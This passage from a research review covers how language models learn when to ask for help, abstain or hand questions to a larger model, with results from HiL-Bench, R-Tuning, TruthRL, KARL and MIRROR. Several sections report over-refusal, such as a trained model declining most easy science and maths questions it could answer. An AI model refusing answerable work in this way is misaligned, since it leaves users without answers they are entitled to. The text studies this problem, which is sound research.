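| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |

GPT-5.5 did best of the ten models Trinh and colleagues tested, passing 29% of all tasks with an Ask-F1 of 53%. It did much better than the others on software tasks, passing 32%.

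The fall in pass rates makes the models' questioning look worse than it is, because one missed blocker is enough to fail a task. Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the SQL blockers. If it had a 61% chance of resolving each of four blockers independently, it would resolve all four in 14% of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts about 36% of the time. Its actual pass rate was 39.3%. This rough calculation supports the paper's view that the failures come more from missed questions than from weak SQL.

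The models missed blockers in different ways. SQL tasks had four blockers on average, but GPT-5.3-Codex asked only one question per task. Gemini asked 6.6 questions, and about a third were relevant. Opus 4.6 asked 4.5, and slightly over half were relevant.

Trinh and colleagues also used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failures. They conclude that the GPT models rarely notice that anything is missing, which would be a failure of monitoring, while Claude notices but doesn't act, which would be a monitoring-control gap. But the evidence about Claude is thin. They report that in 45% of one class of SQL failures (9 of 20), Claude recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. All of these failures came from the version of the test without ask_human, where Claude had nobody to ask. With ask_human available, the figure was 8 of 20. Those eight are real examples of the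 gap, but they are too few to explain most of Claude's failures.

### Rewarding relevant questions

Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B by reinforcement learning with LoRA to find out whether a model can learn to ask for help. They did separate training runs for SQL and software, each with 120 tasks for training and 30 others for testing.

Each question that targets a blocker earns 0.3, and each irrelevant or repeated question loses 0.1. At the end of the task, the agent also earns the share of blockers it asked about. In a task with four blockers, finding a new one is therefore worth 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55. If a question has probability q of doing so, asking has a positive expected reward when

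$$0.55q - 0.1(1-q) > 0,$$

which means q must be above about 15%. The reward thus favours asking even when a question will probably be irrelevant. Of the three agents in the worked example, the one that asks ten questions earns 2.0, the one that asks four earns 1.4 and the one that asks fifty earns −2.6. The reward therefore prefers full coverage where Ask-F1 is indifferent, but it still punishes extreme over-asking.

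No part of the reward depends on whether the agent completes the task, so any rise in the pass rate must come from better information or from some side effect of training.

The edition of the paper on Scale's website, *HiL Bench*, prints the scores on a chart:

| Test domain | Ask-F1 before | Ask-F1 after training on the other domain | Ask-F1 after training on the same domain | Pass@3 before | Pass@3 after training on the same domain |
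|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | 18% | 30% | 46% | 11% | 24% |
| Software | 4% | 12% | 21% | 1% | 7% |

The chart doesn't label the transfer scores clearly, but they appear to be 30% and 12%. If so, slightly under half of the improvement carried over in each direction. On SQL tasks, training on SQL raised the score by 28 points and training on software raised it by 12. On software tasks, training on software raised the score by 17 points and training on SQL raised it by 8.

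The pass rates are much less certain because each test set has only 30 tasks. The rise amounts to roughly four more tasks passed on SQL and about two more on software.

### Did the model learn a general skill?

In *HiL-Bench*, their own summary, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) call the transfer their most important finding. They conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve and act on it, rather than learning patterns specific to databases or code.

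The transfer rules out some narrow explanations. The model can't have learned only which terms in a BIRD database tend to lack a definition, because that wouldn't help an agent repair a JavaScript program. On the domain it trained on, its precision also rose along with its recall, so it did more than ask more questions.

However, the two domains are very similar apart from their subject. Annotators followed the same rules in both, every task has three to five blockers, and the same model answers the agent's questions through the ask_human tool. Qwen could improve by learning to use the tool, to ask about one detail at a time, and to try a different question when the reply is "irrelevant question". These habits would help with both SQL and software, even if the model became no better at recognising when it lacked information. They could have a large effect on software, where its Ask-F1 started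 at 4%.

The main problem is that every task in this experiment is incomplete. A model that always asks a few specific questions before finishing would never be wrong to ask, and neither the reward nor the test would show that it asks just as many when nothing is missing. *AM-Bench* (2026) has the control that this experiment lacks. It gives an agent a complete version of a task and matched versions with something missing or ambiguous, and records how often the agent asks for clarification in each. The equivalent for Qwen would be to test the trained model on the SWE-Bench Pro and BIRD tasks as they were before the annotators changed them.

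Training also needs to be compared with better instructions. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) gave commercial coding agents detailed guidance on when to ask. The pass rate of OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 7% to 53%, but that of Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, rose only from 3% to 15%. The instructions that worked best for Codex said that it must ask or it would fail the task, which is always true on this benchmark. Qwen may have learned much the same rule from its training.

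The results show that a model can learn to ask more useful questions and that some of this ability carries over to another subject. They don't show whether the model learned to recognize when a task is missing information.

### Asking only when something is missing

Other researchers have included complete requests in the test. *CLEAT* (2026) trains agents to clarify instructions and evaluates them on IN3, a benchmark with both vague and complete instructions. The trained agent asked before answering on 85.6% of the vague instructions and made the right decision about whether to ask on 83.95% of all instructions. Since the overall rate is lower than the rate on vague instructions, the agent must have asked unnecessarily on at least 16% of the complete ones. It still had the highest overall accuracy of the methods compared, and some methods that asked about as often on vague instructions had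 much lower overall accuracy.

Prompting alone often changes how often a model asks questions about ambiguous and fully specified tasks together. *Ambig-DS* (2026) found that encouraging data-science agents to ask led them to ask questions about both kinds of task. On the fully specified tasks, most questions were about style, repeated what the agent already knew or fell outside the task. Telling the agents to ask sparingly removed many of these questions, but the agents then often chose an interpretation of an ambiguous task without saying so.

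*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) tests how well a model chooses between calling a tool, asking the user a follow-up question and admitting that its tools can't answer the request. Training on pairs of better and worse choices improved these decisions considerably more than ordinary fine-tuning did. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues found that preference training made an overcautious model refuse fewer questions it could answer. In *When2Call*, though, the right choice depends on the request and the available tools, not on the model's knowledge.

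A question is also useless if the user can't answer it. For software tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) rewards an 8-billion-parameter model, CLARITI, for asking questions that are relevant to the task and that the user can answer. With CLARITI's questions, a coding agent solved 36.8% of underspecified tasks, which is 88% of the rate with complete instructions. The agent did about as well with GPT-5's questions, but GPT-5 asked 5.1 questions on average and CLARITI asked 3.0. This is good evidence that training can reduce the burden on users without losing the benefit of asking. Because the tasks were all underspecified, the result is weaker evidence about when a model should not ask.

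*Ask on Demand* (2026) varies only how a system decides when its agents ask for help. The agents work in parallel and can request help from one another, and a gate decides which requests go ahead. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated phone and web apps, the system completed 62.8% of tasks with a trained gate, 57.5% with a gate that followed a prompt, and 56.7% when every request went ahead. The trained gate also cost slightly less to run than the other two. On a simulated shopping site, gating made little difference, with success rates of 45.5%, 45.0% and 44.0% respectively.

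### Searching, or passing the question to a larger model

When the helper is a search engine, the model's knowledge matters again, because looking up something it already knows wastes time. *MMSearch-R1* (2025) used a reward based on the outcome to train a model that answers questions about images. After training, the model answered more questions correctly without searching. The paper interprets this as the model better recognizing the limits of its knowledge, but it also reports that training improved the model's recall. A model that recalls more will get more questions right without searching, even if it is no better at deciding when to search.

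Search can also return nothing useful, and training a model to search may make it worse at admitting this. *BAPO* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning made search agents more accurate on complex questions but less aware of which ones they couldn't answer, and that they almost never said "I don't know". Its remedy, which resembles KARL's, is a group-based reward that encourages "I don't know" only when the agent appears unable to answer the question.

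A model's activations may be a better guide to whether it needs a tool than its stated confidence. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) trained a probe on the activations of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict whether it needed a tool. At one setting, using the probe to decide gave higher accuracy with fewer tool calls than a rule based on the model's stated confidence. The probe's prediction sets the opening words of the response, which steer the model towards a tool call or a direct answer, so the model itself doesn't learn to make the decision.

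A similar division is common when a small model answers first and passes difficult questions to a larger one. *Gatekeeper* (2025) fine-tunes the small model to be more confident when it is right and less confident when it is wrong. As with RLCR, something outside the model acts on that confidence. Here, a program passes a question to the larger model when the small model's confidence falls below a chosen threshold. An adjustable weight in the training objective sets how much accuracy the small model gives up for a clearer confidence signal.

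Without such training, a small model's confidence may carry almost no information about whether its answer is right. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) found that the small models it tested had almost zero average uncertainty over the words of an answer, whether the answer was right or wrong.

A handover system can look more self-aware than it is, because some questions are obviously hard from their wording. According to *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026), earlier studies of such systems compared their signals with random handovers, learned routers and the probabilities of the model's words, but apparently never with difficulty estimated from the question's text alone. Ackerman's Delegate Game did include such controls, and the remaining correlations were modest. *Evaluating Escalation Signals* also found that, on synthetic arithmetic, confidence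 based on word probabilities did worse than chance in four measurements, meaning that the model tended to be more confident when it was wrong. A small model that learned to follow that signal would tend to keep the problems it was getting wrong and hand over the ones it could solve.

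## Whether the training carries over to unfamiliar questions

Most of the gains described so far come from test questions much like the training questions, but users will also ask a deployed model other kinds of questions. The topic may be new, as when a model trained on chemistry and law gets a question about philosophy. The format may also be new, as when a model that learned to say "I don't know" to short trivia questions has to take a multiple-choice exam or report which of two answers it is more confident in. The reason for doubt can differ too. Most abstention training uses facts that the model hasn't learned, but a user may ask a question with a false premise, such as in which year Einstein won his second Nobel Prize (he won only one), or leave out a figure that the answer depends on.

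A model could handle one of these changes and fail at another. On a new topic, it needs a confidence signal that still predicts its errors. In a new format, it may have a good signal but not use it as the format requires. Confidence may be little help when a question has a false premise. If asked when Einstein won his second Nobel Prize, a model can be highly confident in the year he won his only one and give that year without detecting the mistake in the question.

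### Predicting accuracy on a new topic

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, fine-tuned ten fairly small open models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, to predict their own accuracy on a question before answering it. The models answered without writing out any reasoning. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU-Pro (academic subjects), MedMCQA (medicine) and a set of generated arithmetic problems. MMLU-Pro and the arithmetic set each had a four-option and a ten-option version, which made five datasets.

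The researchers used each topic for either training or testing, never both. On MMLU-Pro, models trained on eleven subjects, including physics and law, and were tested on computer science, history and philosophy. In medicine, the test topics were ophthalmology, physiology and skin. In arithmetic, the test was multiplication by a one-digit number, while the training problems included addition, subtraction and multiplication by larger numbers. The researchers chose the topics so that the models got similar shares of training and test questions right, so harder questions can't explain much of any drop in the quality of the models' confidence on the test topics.

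With multiple-choice questions, the researchers could calculate accuracy and output consistency exactly. A model's accuracy on a question is the probability it gives to the right option. If there are M options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over them, then

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}.$$

Consistency is 0 when all the options have equal probability and 1 when one option has all of it. Suppose a model gives Sydney a 97% probability of being Australia's capital, and Canberra and two other cities 1% each. Its consistency is 0.88 and its accuracy is 0.01. If it swaps the probabilities for Sydney and Canberra, its consistency is still 0.88 but its accuracy is 0.97.

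The correlation between a model's confidence and its accuracy on the test topics averaged 0.04 before training and 0.73 after, and it rose for every model and dataset. But the method of measuring confidence also changed. Before training, the researchers asked each model to write its confidence as a percentage. Afterwards, they read it from the model's activations with a linear probe, which they had trained together with a LoRA adapter. Some of the gain may come from the probe, because activations can contain information that a model's stated confidence leaves out. Fitting a probe to the original models would show how much the adapters added.

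### Accuracy nearby, consistency further away

On the medical test topics, the trained confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated at 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with output consistency. Its confidence was often far too high on questions it reliably got wrong. The model also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate for blind guessing among four options.

A model would behave like this if it could tell how concentrated its probability was, but not whether it had settled on the right option. Suppose that when it gives one option 97%, that option is right four times out of five. Its average accuracy on these questions is

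$$0.8 \times 0.97 + 0.2 \times 0.01 \approx 0.78.$$

Training penalises the squared error of the prediction, so the best this model can do is predict 0.78 every time. This is 19 points too low for four of the questions and 77 points too high for the fifth. When the model spreads its probability evenly over four options, its accuracy is exactly 25%, so its predictions go no lower.

On arithmetic, however, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency, so its confidence was low on many problems where it would consistently choose a wrong option. The other models mostly showed the same contrast. On average, the correlation with accuracy was 0.12 lower than the correlation with consistency on the academic and medical questions, but 0.27 higher on arithmetic.

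Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the test resembles the training. Multiplying by 7 is more like multiplying by 47 than history is like physics. To test this explanation, they gave each trained model the test questions from all five datasets. Models trained on arithmetic followed consistency on academic and medical questions, where the correlation with accuracy was 0.14 lower. Models trained on academic or medical questions followed consistency on every test set, including arithmetic.

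They also measured how far each test question was from its 100 nearest training questions, using a separate model that places texts with similar meanings close together. For more distant questions, the confidence figure tended to be closer to consistency and further from accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49. Arithmetic problems all look alike, so they probably account for many of the shortest distances, and the pattern may partly reflect something else about arithmetic.

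How the models changed during training is better evidence that familiarity matters in other subjects too. On the academic and medical datasets, their confidence at first followed consistency on both the training and test questions. With more training, it followed accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but on the test topics it still followed consistency more closely than accuracy. The models had learned which training questions they tended to get wrong, and this didn't help them with other topics. A developer who tested such a model only on questions close to its training data could wrongly conclude that it had learned to detect its mistakes in general.

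Yax and colleagues describe consistency as first-person metacognition and knowledge of past accuracy as third-person metacognition. Consistency is a property of the model's own state, so it is available for any question. Knowledge of past accuracy resembles what an outside observer would learn by watching the model answer familiar questions. For arithmetic, the adapters may also have learned to work out some of the products, since knowing which types of problem the model usually gets right would hardly produce a correlation of 0.99 on individual problems.

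A network's final activations determine its output probabilities, so a probe there might only measure how concentrated those probabilities are. The researchers therefore retrained the models with the probe halfway through the network. The average correlation with accuracy fell to 0.55, but Qwen3.5-9B's confidence on the medical questions still followed consistency (0.88) more closely than accuracy (0.76). In arithmetic, confidence largely stopped following accuracy.

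### What this means for firmly held errors

Output consistency is a useful guide on a new topic when a model's consistent answers are right more often than its inconsistent ones. A model that used consistency to decide when to abstain would withhold the answers it gives inconsistently. But it would still name Sydney as Australia's capital if it gave that answer every time, and learning about its mistakes in physics or law would not help it recognise this one. The Haifa students had the same problem with deceptive questions.

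Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to detect such errors on its own, because it can learn falsehoods in its training text as firmly as facts. Their experiment does not establish this, since the models had to answer immediately. A model that first wrote out what it had learned about Australia's government might detect the contradiction. The models were also small, and results may differ for larger ones.

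The experiment doesn't test any decisions, because the researchers trained the adapters only to predict accuracy, and a model with one attached could no longer answer questions. A developer could run the model once with the adapter to get a confidence figure and once without it to get an answer, then have a program withhold the doubtful answers. That would make use of the confidence figures, but it wouldn't show that the model itself had learned to abstain on new topics.

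### Medical, legal and misleading questions

In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth tested how far training carries over when the model states its confidence as a number. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B on a mixture of MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and TriviaQA. For each training question, they sampled ten answers and trained the model to give the most common one. That answer's share of the ten was its consistency score, and they set its target confidence based on how often answers with that score were right. For example, if answers that a model gave all ten times were right 70% of the time, their target would be about 70%.

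This training didn't change the models' accuracy, so better answers can't explain the improvement in their confidence estimates. On new questions from the training datasets, GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC rose by 0.17 on average after training on each dataset separately, and its calibration error fell by 0.57. Training on a mixture of the datasets produced similar gains. On three datasets outside the mixture, the model trained this way gained only 0.05 in AUROC, and its calibration error fell by 0.03. Calibration error was already lower there, so it had less room to improve.

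The table gives results for each new dataset. MetaMedQA contains medical questions, LegalBench tests legal reasoning, and TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions. Each cell shows AUROC followed by calibration error for GPT-4.1-mini's confidence ratings. The last two columns involve a second task, in which the model compares its confidence in two questions.

| Test | Before training | Trained on ratings | Trained on comparisons | Trained on both |
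|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMedQA | 0.71 / 0.23 | 0.75 / 0.18 | 0.69 / 0.27 | 0.79 / 0.15 |
| LegalBench | 0.58 / 0.33 | 0.63 / 0.20 | 0.58 / 0.27 | 0.66 / 0.15 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.67 / 0.10 | 0.73 / 0.18 | 0.63 / 0.13 | 0.76 / 0.13 |

Training on ratings improved both measures in medicine and law. But an AUROC of 0.63 on LegalBench is still poor. A program that withheld low-confidence legal answers would let through many wrong answers and discard many right ones.

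On TruthfulQA, confidence ranked the answers better after training, but its calibration got worse. This is probably because the researchers converted consistency into confidence targets on a scale fitted to trivia, school maths and exam questions. There is no reason for that scale to fit TruthfulQA's questions, which were chosen because people often get them wrong. When the researchers skipped the conversion and trained GPT-4.1-mini to report raw consistency, its AUROC was about the same but its calibration error on the training datasets was 0.27 higher, so the ranking came from consistency and the conversion adjusted the scale.

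If a model's confidence is too high or too low overall on a new subject, a fixed threshold makes it answer too many questions or too few, even if it ranks the questions well by how likely it is to be right. Someone could correct the threshold using a sample of marked answers from that subject, but no such sample is available when the model is first asked about it.

Training on a mixture of subjects also seems to help. For the comparison task, training on only one of the three datasets brought little or no improvement on the other two. In some cases performance got worse, as when a model trained on TriviaQA was tested on GSM8K.

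### Rating one answer or comparing two

In the comparison task, the model sees two questions, chooses the one it is more confident about, and then answers both. If ratings and comparisons depended on the same internal estimate, training on either should improve the other. But training GPT-4.1-mini on comparisons did not improve its ratings on average, as the table shows.

Training on ratings didn't improve the model's comparisons either. The first measure was how often the model chose the question on which its sampled answers were more consistent, with 0.5 as chance. Averaged over the three new datasets, this was 0.60 before training and 0.58 after training on ratings. Training on comparisons raised it to 0.67, and training on both tasks raised it to 0.73. On the second measure, which used correctness instead of consistency, training on ratings also produced no significant average gain.

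Steyvers and colleagues conclude that a model learns the two tasks as separate routines, and that training on both lets it share some of what it learns between them. GPT-4.1-mini trained on both tasks did better at ratings and comparisons than the versions trained on only one. Llama 3.1 70B's ratings also improved, but adding ratings to the training lowered its comparison score from 0.69 to 0.66. The evidence from these two models suggests that joint training does not reliably improve both tasks.

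A model with better confidence ratings therefore may not make better decisions about whether to answer, which is another task with its own format. Steyvers and colleagues don't test abstention. Transfer can happen, as when delegation training improved Llama 3.1 8B's confidence reports, but researchers need to test for it with each pair of tasks.

### Abstention on new topics

Zhang and colleagues, who introduced R-Tuning, ran an early test of whether abstention training carries over to new topics. They trained models on half the subjects in ParaRel or MMLU and tested their confidence on the other half. They report average precision, which rises when confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, but also when the model gets more answers right. R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in four of six comparisons on the new subjects. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA gained 13 points on ParaRel and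 10 on MMLU. The smaller models gained about 1 and 2 points in two comparisons and lost about 1 and 3 in the other two.

The R-Tuning paper also reports training models on a mixture of five datasets and testing them on HaluEval, where R-Tuning again scored higher. The paper describes HaluEval as unseen, but the benchmark's question-answering part is built from HotpotQA, one of the five training datasets, so it is a weak test of whether the training carries over to new topics.

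Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG with the TruthRL reward and tested them on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which requires longer chains of facts than HotpotQA. The questions in all three have short factual answers, as in CRAG, so the format hardly changes. The table compares Llama 3.1 8B trained with TruthRL with the version trained on a right-or-wrong reward, both without documents to consult.

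| Test | Right answers | Wrong answers | Accuracy when answering (TruthRL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 42.8 → 38.7% | 57.2 → 16.3% | 70% |
| Natural Questions | 47.4 → 43.8% | 52.6 → 30.9% | 59% |
| HotpotQA | 40.2 → 33.2% | 59.8 → 18.9% | 64% |
| MuSiQue | 16.4 → 8.2% | 83.6 → 16.0% | 34% |

On every set, TruthRL removed a much larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones, so its abstentions remained selective. However, it lost half of the right answers on MuSiQue, compared with about a tenth on CRAG. Under the TruthRL reward, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 50%. Only 34% of the answers it gave to MuSiQue questions were right, so refusing every question would have scored higher. The model gave many answers that it should have withheld, as well as withholding some that were worth giving, which suggests that its confidence was a poorer guide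 on these questions.

Gao and colleagues trained models on Natural Questions and tested them on questions that differ more from the training data. TriviaQA is the closest to that data, BioASQ has short biomedical questions, and ARC-Challenge has multiple-choice school science questions. Each cell below gives the share of right answers lost, followed by the share of wrong answers avoided, for Llama 3.1 8B. The baseline is ordinary supervised fine-tuning for R-Tuning and the right-or-wrong reward for the other two.

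| Test | R-Tuning | TruthRL reward | KARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 38% / 69% | 38% / 74% | 24% / 62% |
| TriviaQA | 21% / 71% | 20% / 73% | 12% / 63% |
| BioASQ | 48% / 86% | 41% / 88% | 13% / 72% |
| ARC-Challenge | 87% / 92% | 13% / 43% | 3% / 38% |

A model that withheld answers at random would lose the same share of right and wrong ones. (The baselines are separately trained models, so differences in their ability to answer also affect these figures.)

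On biomedical questions, all three methods remained selective. Over-refusal rose for R-Tuning and the TruthRL reward, which lost a larger share of right answers than on Natural Questions. KARL lost a smaller share, so a new subject doesn't always increase over-refusal.

After KARL training, Qwen2.5 7B also lost no more of its right answers on BioASQ than on Natural Questions, about 29% on each. But its abstention was less effective on the new subject, avoiding only 45% of the wrong answers on BioASQ compared with 62% on Natural Questions.

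### Multiple choice, maths and puzzles

The methods differ more clearly on ARC-Challenge, the multiple-choice test. After R-Tuning, Llama abstained on 87.8% of the questions, although the original model answered 81.7% of all the questions correctly. It lost nearly as large a share of its right answers as of its wrong ones, so it was close to refusing regardless of whether the original model was right. These school science questions were much easier for the original model than Natural Questions, where it got 38.7% right, so difficulty can't explain the refusals. The model may have learned to refuse questions that don't look like the ones it was trained to answer.

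The extent of the problem depends on the model. After the same kind of training, Qwen2.5 7B abstained on 45% of ARC-Challenge questions and 87% of Natural Questions, so the new format didn't cause its over-refusal.

Reinforcement learning did not cause a collapse of this kind, but its benefits also shrank. On ARC-Challenge, Llama trained with the TruthRL reward gave 10.5 fewer right answers per hundred questions and 7.6 fewer wrong ones. The reward penalizes a wrong answer as much as it credits a right one, so Llama's score under that reward fell. With KARL, Llama gave only 2.4 fewer right answers and 6.7 fewer wrong ones. Qwen trained with KARL declined only 2.3% of the questions and avoided 15% of the wrong answers. Some fall in abstention is reasonable on an easy test, since fewer questions are below the threshold.

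Maths shows a similar contrast. In the experiments by Wei and colleagues, a Llama model trained with R-Tuning on CRAG abstained on 91.3% of GSM8K problems and got 2.4% right, while the original model got 83% right. Part of the loss may come from reduced maths ability rather than over-refusal. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same factual questions, with no refusals in the data, reduced accuracy on GSM8K to 16.3%. If R-Tuning did similar damage, the trained model could no longer solve many of the problems it refused, and refusing them was sensible.

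R-Tuning can also make a model too willing to answer. On CRAG questions that ask the model to compare two things, such as which is larger, the R-Tuning model abstained on only 5.8% and got 43.7% wrong, even though its training had included CRAG. Together with the maths result, this suggests that the model's refusals depended heavily on the kind of question and not enough on its chance of being right.

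The GSM8K maths test gives little evidence about whether TruthRL's abstention carries over to unfamiliar questions, because the model abstained on only 2.7% of the problems. The model kept its maths ability, getting 84.6% right. Its wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7%, but nearly half of that fall came from getting more problems right. Wei and colleagues nonetheless count the result as evidence that TruthRL generalises well beyond factual questions.

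The models abstained more on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, so its results are more informative. After training with the TruthRL reward on Natural Questions, Gao and colleagues' Llama model declined 28.1% of these tasks. It gave 9.8 fewer right answers and 18.3 fewer wrong ones per hundred tasks than with the right-or-wrong reward. The KARL model declined 11.3%, giving 0.7 fewer right answers and 10.6 fewer wrong ones. The training contained only factual questions, so this is fairly good evidence that some of what models learn about when to abstain can also apply to reasoning.

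### False premises and missing information

Gao and colleagues tested abstention only on questions that have an answer, so their results don't show whether a model would detect a false premise or a missing fact. Zhang and colleagues' R-Tuning models refused 87 to 99% of unanswerable questions, such as those with false premises, while the original models refused 2 to 28%, even though the prompt allowed them to decline. But that test had no answerable questions for comparison.

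The later results on ARC-Challenge and GSM8K provide a rough comparison, and they make the high refusal rates less impressive. A model that refuses about 90% of ordinary school questions may also refuse 90% of questions with false premises without detecting the false premises. The later experiments used a newer Llama model and replaced answers with "I don't know", whereas Zhang and colleagues' main method adds "I am unsure" after an answer. Their original models may therefore have been more selective, but we can't tell from the published refusal rates.

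AbstentionBench could test this kind of transfer more fairly, because it includes questions that a model should answer as well as ones it should not. Kirichenko and colleagues group the latter by the reason for abstaining:

- **Unknown answer:** nobody has established the answer.
- **False premise:** the question assumes something untrue.
- **Stale information:** the answer may have changed since the model's training.
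- **Subjective question:** the answer depends on personal views or experience.
- **Missing context:** the background leaves out a necessary detail.
- **Unclear intent:** the question doesn't make clear what the user wants.

The benchmark includes some maths and science questions in two versions, one complete and one without the background. A model trained to abstain on unknown facts should answer the complete version and decline the other, whereas a model that had only learned to decline maths questions in general would decline both. The incomplete versions are quite an easy test, though, because the researchers removed everything before the final question, and a user is more likely to leave out a single detail.

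Kirichenko and colleagues tested general-purpose models, not ones trained specifically to abstain. They found that a model's skill with one kind of uncertainty was a poor guide to its skill with another. Models abstained on nearly all of one set of questions with unknown answers, but on almost none of the medical questions in MediQ, which have missing details. Greater accuracy on answerable questions also didn't always come with better abstention. On the school maths problems, more accurate models abstained more when the background was missing, but on FreshQA, which tests knowledge of events that may have changed, they abstained less when their information was out of date.

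Training can also make a model better at handling some kinds of uncertainty and worse at handling another. While Tülu 3 learned from example responses, its abstention improved on most kinds of questions but fell sharply on those with missing context. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the examples contained too few incomplete questions, and suggest adding more.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao added unanswerable maths problems to the training, and their model also learned to refuse unanswerable factual questions. This is the most encouraging result for transfer between kinds of uncertainty, although the test had no answerable factual questions for comparison. Transfer in the opposite direction, from unknown facts to missing information, matters just as much for methods trained on trivia. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* suggests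 that reasoning models already have an internal signal that a problem can't be solved, which gives some reason for hope. Training might then only need to connect that signal to the decision whether to answer, but a model trained to act on uncertainty about recalled facts may not be using that signal at all.

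## Closing the gap without training

A developer who can't count on trained abstention to carry over to unfamiliar questions can leave the model's weights unchanged and instead add a program around the model or change its prompt. The program can use some measure of the model's confidence to determine which answers reach the user and which questions go to a helper. The prompt can state the penalty for a mistake or remind the model to consider its confidence.

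### The case for taking the decision away

Deciding whether to answer is simple arithmetic once the confidence and the penalty for mistakes are known, but models often do it badly. In RiskEval, applying the payoff rule to the models' stated confidence raised all ten scores. A program can do this calculation exactly, so there may be little reason to train a network to approximate it.

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, works out the rule for a small model that can pass its work to a larger one. Suppose a wrong final answer costs L, a handover costs γ, and the larger model is right with probability q. If the small model's chance of being right is b, keeping the question costs (1 − b)L on average and handing it over costs γ + (1 − q)L. Leaving aside the small model's running costs, the program should hand over when

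$$b < q - \frac{\gamma}{L}.$$

This is the earlier threshold for seeking help, with the helper's mistakes included explicitly. If the helper is right 90% of the time and a handover is 0.15 times as bad as a mistake, the threshold is 75%. It rises to 82.5% if mistakes become twice as bad, and falls to 45% if the helper is right only 60% of the time. An operator can adjust for either change by editing a number, whereas a model trained with a fixed reward would need more training.

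Shaikh gives two other reasons to keep the confidence estimate separate from the decision. People can log and inspect an estimate such as "22% likely to be right", which helps them oversee the system. The estimate can also improve with every labelled attempt, including those where the right decision was obvious.

An outside rule also avoids some of the problems with abstention training. Training never rewards the model for refusing, so the model can't fall into the abstention trap. Later fine-tuning can't erase the rule, because it is outside the model, but fine-tuning could still make the confidence signal less reliable.

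### Sixteen models and an outside router

Wang (2026) makes the boldest claim for outside control in *MIRROR*, a benchmark that tested 16 models, including DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several versions of Llama. It first measured each model's accuracy in eight areas, such as arithmetic, spatial reasoning and social reasoning, and counted an area as weak if the model scored below its own median there.

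The models then worked on tasks with two parts, each from a different area. They could answer a part themselves, use a tool or defer. The main measure, the confident failure rate, is the share of weak-area parts that a model answered by itself and got wrong. Wang compared four conditions:

| Condition | Confident failure rate |
|---|---|
| No information about its own performance | 0.600 |
| The model sees its own scores | 0.605 |
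| Scores plus an instruction on how to act | 0.514 |
| A program routes questions according to the scores | 0.143 |

Showing models their scores made no significant difference, the instruction helped somewhat, and the outside router helped most. Wang concludes that the bottleneck is control and that safer agents will come from outside control rather than better self-knowledge.

The second row is good evidence that models don't reliably act on information about their weaknesses. But the scores described whole areas, and a model that learns it gets 40% of spatial questions right still doesn't know which ones it will get wrong. The experiment doesn't test whether models would make better decisions if they had more accurate confidence in individual answers, so it can't rule out better self-knowledge as a remedy.

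### What the router improved

Much of the fall to 0.143 follows from how the benchmark defines failure. The confident failure rate counts only mistakes that a model makes on its own in weak areas. A router that sends questions in those areas to a helper removes the failures from the count, even if the helper answers incorrectly.

This definition also distorts a comparison between routing by area and routing by the model's confidence in each answer. When each method handed over about 48% of the parts, the three confidence-based methods had confident failure rates of 30 to 32%, while area routing had a rate of 0%, which the definition guarantees.

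Suppose a model faces 50 questions in weak areas, where it would get 35 wrong, and 50 in strong areas, where it would get 20 wrong. A router that hands over all the weak-area questions has a confident failure rate of zero but leaves 20 mistakes. A router with a perfect confidence signal could also hand over 50 questions, all of them among the 55 the model would get wrong. If the five remaining mistakes are in weak areas, its confident failure rate is 10%, so it looks worse than the first router even though it leaves a quarter as many mistakes.

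Outside routing also handed over far more work than the models did on their own. A separate analysis of 11 models shows how many parts they still answered and how many of those answers were right:

| Condition | Answered by the model | Right answers from the model | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 89.8% | 32.4% | 36% |
| Own scores | 84.7% | 31.0% | 37% |
| Scores and instruction | 76.5% | 28.8% | 38% |
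| Outside routing | 45.7% | 21.0% | 46% |

Compared with the first condition, the instruction led the models to give up 13.3 answers per hundred parts, of which 3.6 would have been right, or 27%. The router gave up 44.1, of which 11.4 would have been right, or 26%. The answers that the instructed models gave up were thus about as likely to be wrong as those the router took away. The main difference was that the router took away more than three times as many. Staying equally selective at that volume is an achievement, but these figures don't suggest that the models were much worse at choosing what to hand over. (The comparison is rough, because the conditions did not all cover the same task formats.)

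Wang reports that 38.7% of the router's escalations were unnecessary, so the router prevented about 1.6 failures for each unnecessary escalation. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the helper's cost and accuracy. In the 11-model analysis, the helper is always right, and the share of parts that end up correct rises from 42.6% to 75.3%.

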